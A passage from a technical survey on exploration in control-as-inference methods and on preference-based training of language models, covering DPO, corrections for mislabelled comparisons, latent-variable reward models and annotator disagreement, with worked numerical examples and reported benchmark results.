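over all visit probabilities that the dynamics allow. The square root combines a bonus σ²/(2α) with an entropy term −α log λ, using the α that makes their sum smallest. Each state and action therefore has its own temperature, α(s, a) = σ(s, a)/√(−2 log λ(s, a)), which is zero where nothing is uncertain. In the one-unknown-action problem, with σ = 2 for action 2, this objective tries action 2 with probability 44 per cent however many distractors there are, and it never picks a distractor. K-learning is essentially the special case in which all the temperatures must be equal.

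The objective is an upper bound on the expected value of the best policy. An agent that overvalues an action takes it, and the resulting data correct the error by shrinking σ, which tightens the bound. By contrast, raising an upper bound was a mistake in inverse reinforcement learning because a frozen policy let the bound rise without limit. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than L √(SAT), again apart from logarithmic factors.

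VAPOR learned DeepSea faster than K-learning and Thompson sampling as the grid grew. A simplified version sets each temperature equal to the estimated uncertainty. On 57 Atari games, it matched the peak score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two thirds as many frames. This version also adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward, so the result alone does not show how much the adaptive entropy contributed.

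*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) returns to a lower bound, which it gets by adding a yes/no variable for whether the agent is uncertain about an action and applying Jensen's inequality to the log-probability of optimality. If the probability of "yes" is u, the resulting reward is (1 − u) × estimated reward + u × uncertainty. An estimate of 0.2 with uncertainty 3 and u = 0.75 gives 2.3, whereas an ordinary bonus would give 3.2. The estimate gets less weight as u rises, while an ordinary bonus leaves its weight unchanged. With suitable settings, *EUBRL*'s regret guarantee holds with high probability in every finite environment, while those for K-learning and VAPOR are averages over a prior.

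### Does the objection apply to control as inference?

Levine's tutorial treats the reward and dynamics as fixed parts of the model, so it doesn't infer them. A planner that knows what action 2 earns doesn't need to investigate it, so the objection doesn't affect the derivation of the bound. But the tutorial also calls the dynamics "in general unknown" and offers "a natural exploration strategy based on entropy maximization". The problem with one unknown action shows that this strategy is not efficient.

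The practical defence of these algorithms is stronger. O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that they can perform extremely well when efficient exploration is not the bottleneck, and that they are easy to combine with neural networks. A robot learning to walk gets slightly more reward for each slightly better step, so random variation soon improves its walking. In DeepSea, by contrast, every step towards the reward except the last lowers the return.

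### Policies, value errors and information

Tolpin's policy inference, which weights whole policies by their expected returns, does not help here. In a one-step choice it gives the same softmax as before, so with ten actions it tries action 2 in 3.9 per cent of cases. Following one sampled policy throughout does not help in the chain either, because only one of the 1,024 deterministic policies reaches the end, and its expected return is no higher than the others'. Tolpin compares acting on a sampled policy to Thompson sampling, but the spread of this posterior comes from the scale of the rewards, which he interprets as uncertainty about preferences, so trying an action does not narrow the posterior.

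Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, do start from ignorance, in the form of Gaussian errors in the estimated Q-values. They ask how far an agent should move from its current policy π when its estimates are noisy, and derive the update

π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Â(s, a)/η(s, a))

where  is the estimated advantage of an action over the policy's average. The temperature η rises with the variance of the error. If η is 1 for an exact estimate and the error variance is three times the prior variance of the advantage, η becomes 4. An advantage of 1 then multiplies an action's probability by 1.28 instead of 2.72 before normalisation, and an advantage of −1 multiplies it by 0.78 instead of 0.37.

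This is a good reason to use a softmax as a cautious step, and Oren and colleagues accordingly take the view that control as inference is optimal improvement rather than a search for the optimal policy. The update raised the strength of a version of AlphaZero by 108 Elo points in 9 × 9 Go and improved soft actor-critic's average score over ten control tasks.

Uncertainty about action 2 makes the agent slower to abandon it but never more likely to try it, because of a simplification in the derivation. Oren and colleagues first average an exponential over the uncertain advantages, as K-learning does. For Gaussian beliefs, that average contains a term that rewards uncertainty. They then replace each advantage with its posterior mean to get a simple formula, which removes the term.

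In active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, agents add the expected information gain, in nats, to the expected reward divided by α. Trying action 2 yields log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, which doubles its weight in the softmax. With ten actions and α = 1, the probability of trying it rises from 3.9 to 7.6 per cent, but with a thousand actions it is still below 0.1 per cent. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action would try action 2 only if α were above 1.44. The theory does not specify how much reward a nat of information is worth.

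*What Information Buys in Active Inference* proves that no constant exchange rate between information and reward is adequate. Information gain about the dynamics falls as 1/n with the number of visits n, while the error in an estimated value falls as 1/√n. Between 100 and 10,000 visits, the information gain shrinks a hundredfold but the error shrinks only tenfold. If early bad luck makes the best action look poor, the information bonus soon becomes too small to make the agent try it again. In the paper's example, a greedy agent permanently abandons the best action with a probability of at least 1/24, however long it runs. Softmax agents with a fixed temperature keep trying the best action, but they also keep taking worse actions at a constant rate, so their regret grows in proportion to time, as the greedy agent's does.

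Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it by the range of future values corrects the mismatch, and regret then grows roughly as √T. For a fixed reward, this guarantee is no better than that of a bonus based on visit counts. The information term has an advantage over bonuses tailored to one value function when the reward changes between episodes in response to the agent's actions. The agent's knowledge of the dynamics does not depend on the reward, so the corrected bonus remains valid for each new goal. A tailored bonus can fail on a goal chosen after data collection, and the paper constructs a case in which its regret grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

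## Preference data for language models: reference policy, implicit reward and mislabelled comparisons

A language model that learns from a fixed set of human judgements cannot test an uncertain reward by trying an action, as an interactive agent can, and some of the judgements are wrong. The data are usually comparisons, in which a person or another model sees two responses to a prompt and marks one as better. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a copy from before this training.

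### The reference model as action prior

If we treat the whole response y to a prompt x as one action, RLHF maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − α KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Papers on language models write β for the weight on the divergence, but it has the same role as the temperature α. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this objective is an evidence lower bound. Dividing the objective by α gives the control bound with a general action prior, here the reference model. This is a lower bound on the log-probability that a response drawn from the reference model is optimal.

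To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) sums the numerator over all possible responses. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = α log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α log Z(x)

Rearranging the objective as in soft actor-critic gives α log Z(x) − α KL(π ‖ π*), so the best policy is π*, which is also the exact posterior. The only randomness in a language model's text comes from the model's own choices, so exact inference is not optimistic here. It can be optimistic when the model acts in an environment that responds at random, if we apply this equivalence to whole trajectories, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) does.

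Suppose a hospital's chatbot can give a visitor answer A or answer B. The reference model chooses A with probability 0.2, and A's reward is 2 higher than B's. At α = 1, π* multiplies the odds of A by e², which raises its probability to 0.65. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always give answer A, even if its reward were only 0.01 higher. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite many experiments in which maximising reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. They concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on practical settings.

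### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF trains a reward model and a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains only the policy. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers A to B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function. It then replaces each reward with the expression above. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two copies of α log Z(x) cancel and leave the margin

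d = α log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − α log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

For a comparison that A won, DPO minimises −log σ(d). In the chatbot example, the two log-ratios under π* are 1.18 and −0.82, so the margin is 2, which equals the original difference in reward.

A similar substitution turned inverse reinforcement learning into behavioural cloning. Here too, the same parameters define a reward and its best policy, which removes the max–min problem. But the comparisons constrain only differences in reward between responses. At α = 1, for example, halving the probability of A and dividing the probability of B by 14.8 also gives a margin of 2. The freed probability goes to responses that nobody has judged.

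de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive DPO from a control-as-inference bound whose optimality variable records which of two trajectories won. They also find that DPO seeks risk to a limited degree. The hospital robot shows why. Suppose people compare one trip down the long corridor with one call to the porter, judging by the reward each actually earned. The corridor wins 95 per cent of the comparisons after an on-time trip and almost none after a late one, or 9.6 per cent overall. With a uniform reference policy and α = 1, DPO would therefore take the corridor 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent under fixed dynamics and 67 per cent under exact inference. However large the reward for a lucky trip, the corridor can win only the one comparison in ten in which the luck occurs.

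### Labels that may be wrong

DPO takes every label as a true report. Suppose instead that the recorded label is the opposite of the labeller's preference with probability ε. If d is the margin in favour of the response marked as better, the probability of the label is

(1 − ε) σ(d) + ε σ(−d)

Whether the label is correct is a latent variable. Let w be the variational probability that it is. Jensen's inequality gives the bound for expectation–maximisation:

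log p(label) ≥ w log [(1 − ε) σ(d)] + (1 − w) log [ε σ(−d)] + H(w)

The E-step sets w to the posterior probability that the label is correct. The M-step adjusts the policy to raise w log σ(d) + (1 − w) log σ(−d), and sets ε to the average of 1 − w.

Let ε = 0.2, and suppose a label favours the response whose reward is lower by 2, so d = −2. The probability that a label is correct and favours this response is 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095, and the probability that it is flipped and favours this response is 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.176. The label is therefore wrong with probability 0.176 / (0.095 + 0.176), or about 0.65. This equals the probability that the chatbot gave answer A, because both calculations multiply prior odds of 0.2 to 0.8 by e². In the other 35 per cent of cases, the labeller did prefer the response with the lower reward, as the Bradley–Terry model allows.

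The flip model trains differently from DPO because the slope of its log-likelihood with respect to d is w − σ(d) instead of 1 − σ(d).

| Margin d | Probability that the label is wrong | Slope in DPO | Slope with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| −2 | 65% | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 97% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

DPO gives the most weight to the labels that most contradict the current policy, while the flip model gives them almost none. For any ε below one half, the slope stays positive, so such a label loses influence but never trains the policy in the opposite direction.

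Two earlier corrections use a fixed ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO) sets w to 1 − ε for every comparison, which amounts to using the prior as the variational distribution and ignoring what the margin reveals about a label. Robust DPO (rDPO) uses the loss

[−(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

whose average over random flips equals DPO's loss on clean labels. Suppose many people compare two responses whose true reward gap is 2. With ε = 0.2, 73 per cent of the labels favour the better response. DPO then learns a margin of 0.99. Both rDPO and the exact flip likelihood recover 2, but cDPO learns 0.56, because it smooths labels that the flips have already blurred.

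### Separating noise from the scale of the reward

If ε is unknown, the same 73 per cent has many explanations:

| ε | Reward gap that fits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.10 |

Comparisons across reward gaps of different sizes can separate them. Suppose A beats B and B beats C by the same share. The gap between A and C is twice as large, so A should beat C in 88 per cent of labels if ε = 0, but in 79 per cent if ε = 0.2. The second figure is lower because flips keep the share below 80 per cent. But with only one label per pair, a flexible network can give every pair its own margin, and the estimate of ε depends on how well the network generalises between similar pairs.

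Margins also grow during training. If d goes from −2 to −4, the probability that the label is wrong rises from 65 to 93 per cent without any new data. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) warn in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that giving suspicious labels less weight enlarges the margins further, so a fixed threshold marks more and more comparisons as doubtful. They therefore divide the margins by a robust estimate of their spread before judging the labels.

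They also prove a limit on how well flipped labels can be detected. Even if we knew the true margin d, and flipped and correct labels were equally likely beforehand, the best guess about whether a given label was flipped would be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp|d|), or 12 per cent at a margin of 2. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires margins of the order of log n, which is about 10 for the 19,852 comparisons in their language-model experiment.

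### Estimating reliability along with the policy

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the expectation–maximisation scheme above with a separate reliability for each annotator. They prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the preference model is already perfectly calibrated. Their experimental data, derived from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with rated responses, had no annotator labels, so they used a single reliability. They added no noise and measured length-corrected win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. RE-PO scored 35.5 per cent with Mistral-7B and 44.1 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 28.5 and 40.8 for DPO, 29.7 and 41.3 for label smoothing (the cDPO loss), and 28.1 and 37.3 for rDPO.

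The gain depends on tuning. The Mistral result came from an initial reliability of 0.9, and initial values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave results between 30.9 and 31.4. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tested RE-PO with one fixed recipe on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and RE-PO's average win rate against DPO was 49.2 per cent.

Cho and colleagues' own method, PLC-DPO, averaged 60.5 per cent, and rDPO came second with 55.5. PLC-DPO treats each label as correct, flipped or a tie. It standardises the margin and converts it into three weights, which mix DPO's loss, the reversed loss and a loss that discourages large margins. Cho and colleagues say that these weights are not calibrated probabilities from a model of the data, so the objective is not an evidence lower bound. When they flipped 5 to 30 per cent of labels, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels stayed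 between 62 and 71 per cent, while rDPO's fell from 49 to 27. That test used single runs on a benchmark of 80 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Luo and colleagues provide a larger comparison. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each preference label its own probability w of being correct. If w were unrestricted, the best fit would treat every label that contradicts the policy as flipped, and reversing all of a policy's preferences would not change how well it fits. A penalty on −log w prevents this by keeping w at 1 unless the contradiction is strong. Unlike an ε below one half shared by all labels, an individual w below one half reverses its label's effect on the policy.

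A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels, and a separate reward model judged its answers to 2,000 prompts. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, averaged over three runs. Both fixed corrections used the true flip rate.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
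| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The order of the first three agrees with the calculation for a gap of 2. Both adaptive methods clearly beat them, but probably not just by finding flips. With no added flips they still scored 53.8 and 52.8. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, 30 per cent of PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped pairs, no more than chance would give. The share for RW-DPO was 51 per cent, yet the two methods' win rates were almost equal. RW-DPO detected less than a third of the flips and also marked 11 to 13 per cent of the unflipped labels. Much of the improvement may come from generally limiting large updates from contradicted labels. However, removing the reversed loss from PLC-DPO cut its average win rate in Cho and colleagues' tests from 59.0 to 51.6, so reversal seems to matter for that method.

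Random flips are also an easy kind of noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability depend on the content of the pair, since some comparisons are harder than others. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a second, outer objective to train a function that weights each comparison. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) discards the roughly 25 per cent of pairs whose labels contradict an existing reward model. In the example with ε = 0.2 and a gap of 2, 35 per cent of the labels discarded by that rule would be correct.

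### Hidden reasons for a preference

A latent variable can also describe how someone reached a judgement. In the Variational Reward Model (VRM), Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, use two. A vector v says how much each objective, such as honesty or helpfulness, matters for the prompt, and a vector z describes the features of a response. Networks predict a distribution for each, and the reward is a function r(v, z). For a comparison between a preferred response (+) and a rejected one (−), the objective is

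E_q[log σ(r(v, z⁺) − r(v, z⁻))] − KL(q(v) ‖ p(v)) − KL(q(z⁺) ‖ p(z)) − KL(q(z⁻) ‖ p(z))

This is a valid lower bound on the log-probability of the preference under the stated priors, but maximising it is not useful. Both feature vectors have the same prior, which does not depend on the text, so each response is equally likely to win whatever the reward function. The log evidence is therefore always log ½ ≈ −0.69, and a model that gives every response the same reward attains this value. The KL terms make more sense as a penalty on how much v and z depend on the text than as part of a bound to tighten.

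VRM nevertheless ranked responses better than an ordinary reward model. Both used a 4-billion-parameter base model and UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 76.7 to 85.4 per cent on safety comparisons, from 86.6 to 89.7 on reasoning, and from 89.0 to 92.4 on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on VRM's rewards, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.4 per cent, against 39.8 with the ordinary reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, VRM's rewards gave a lower win rate than the ordinary model's, 52.0 per cent against 55.3. They also used UltraFeedback's separate scores for each objective to supervise v, but removing this supervision barely changed the accuracy. The experiments do not separate the effect of the KL terms from that of the new architecture.

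Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, make a written evaluation the latent variable. In their method, LatentRM, a language model writes a reasoning trace z about the candidate responses, and a second network reads the trace and gives each response a numerical reward. The probability of a human ranking is an average over all possible traces, and LatentRM maximises the lower bound

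E_z[log p(ranking | x, z)]

where z comes from the language model itself. As in cDPO, the variational distribution equals the prior, so the KL term vanishes. If half the traces give the recorded ranking a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the bound is −1.20, as in the QVIRL example. Training therefore favours traces that reliably lead to the right ranking. For each prompt, the model writes eight traces, and those that make the ranking more probable than average become more likely.

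A distribution that is also conditioned on the ranking could give a tighter bound. Lee and colleagues reject it because it requires training another large model, which might learn to produce justifications for any label. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) do train such a model, for questions whose answers a program can check. The model is given a correct answer. They also average over several traces inside the logarithm. Averaging over two traces from the prior would raise the bound in the example from −1.20 to −0.95.

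The table shows LatentRM's accuracy on two benchmarks outside its training data. The multitask model has the same two parts, but its writer is trained separately to give scores that match the human ranking.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reward, no reasoning | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Written reasoning and scores only | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 72.1 |

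Most of the gain over the plain reward model comes from giving the model an evaluation as input. The latent-variable objective adds 1.1 and 0.2 points, but each method was run only once, so these differences could be due to chance. The plain reward model was still the best on safety comparisons from the training sources.

### People who disagree

The flip model assumes one true preference and treats departures from it, beyond Bradley–Terry randomness, as errors. Yet Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed with each other only 68 and 72 per cent of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found disagreement in more than 30 per cent of examples across two datasets and attributed most of it to individual taste rather than mistakes.

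Suppose 70 per cent of visitors prefer a short answer from the chatbot, 30 per cent prefer a detailed one, and nobody mislabels anything. With a uniform reference model and α = 1, DPO learns to give the short answer 70 per cent of the time. If the flip model assumes a mislabelling rate of ε = 0.2, this rises to 83 per cent. At ε = 0.3, the chatbot always gives the short answer, because the model treats every preference for the detailed answer as a labelling error.

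Estimating a reliability for each annotator can make this worse, because someone who consistently holds the minority view looks like a careless worker. Cao and colleagues trained on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, and estimated that most were reliable, giving less weight to the labels of the rest. The length-corrected win rate with Llama-3-8B rose from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent, but neither result shows whether the annotators given less weight were careless or had different tastes.

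PLC-DPO's tie category does not solve the problem either. On MultiPref, the category's average weight rose only from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.090 for pairs on which people disagreed, and a tie poorly describes two groups with strong, opposite preferences. VRM's objective weights depend on the prompt but not on the person, so they cannot represent the two groups. Asking the same people again would help, because people usually repeat a preference but seldom make the same careless mistake on the same pair, although someone who misunderstood the instructions would also repeat their answers.
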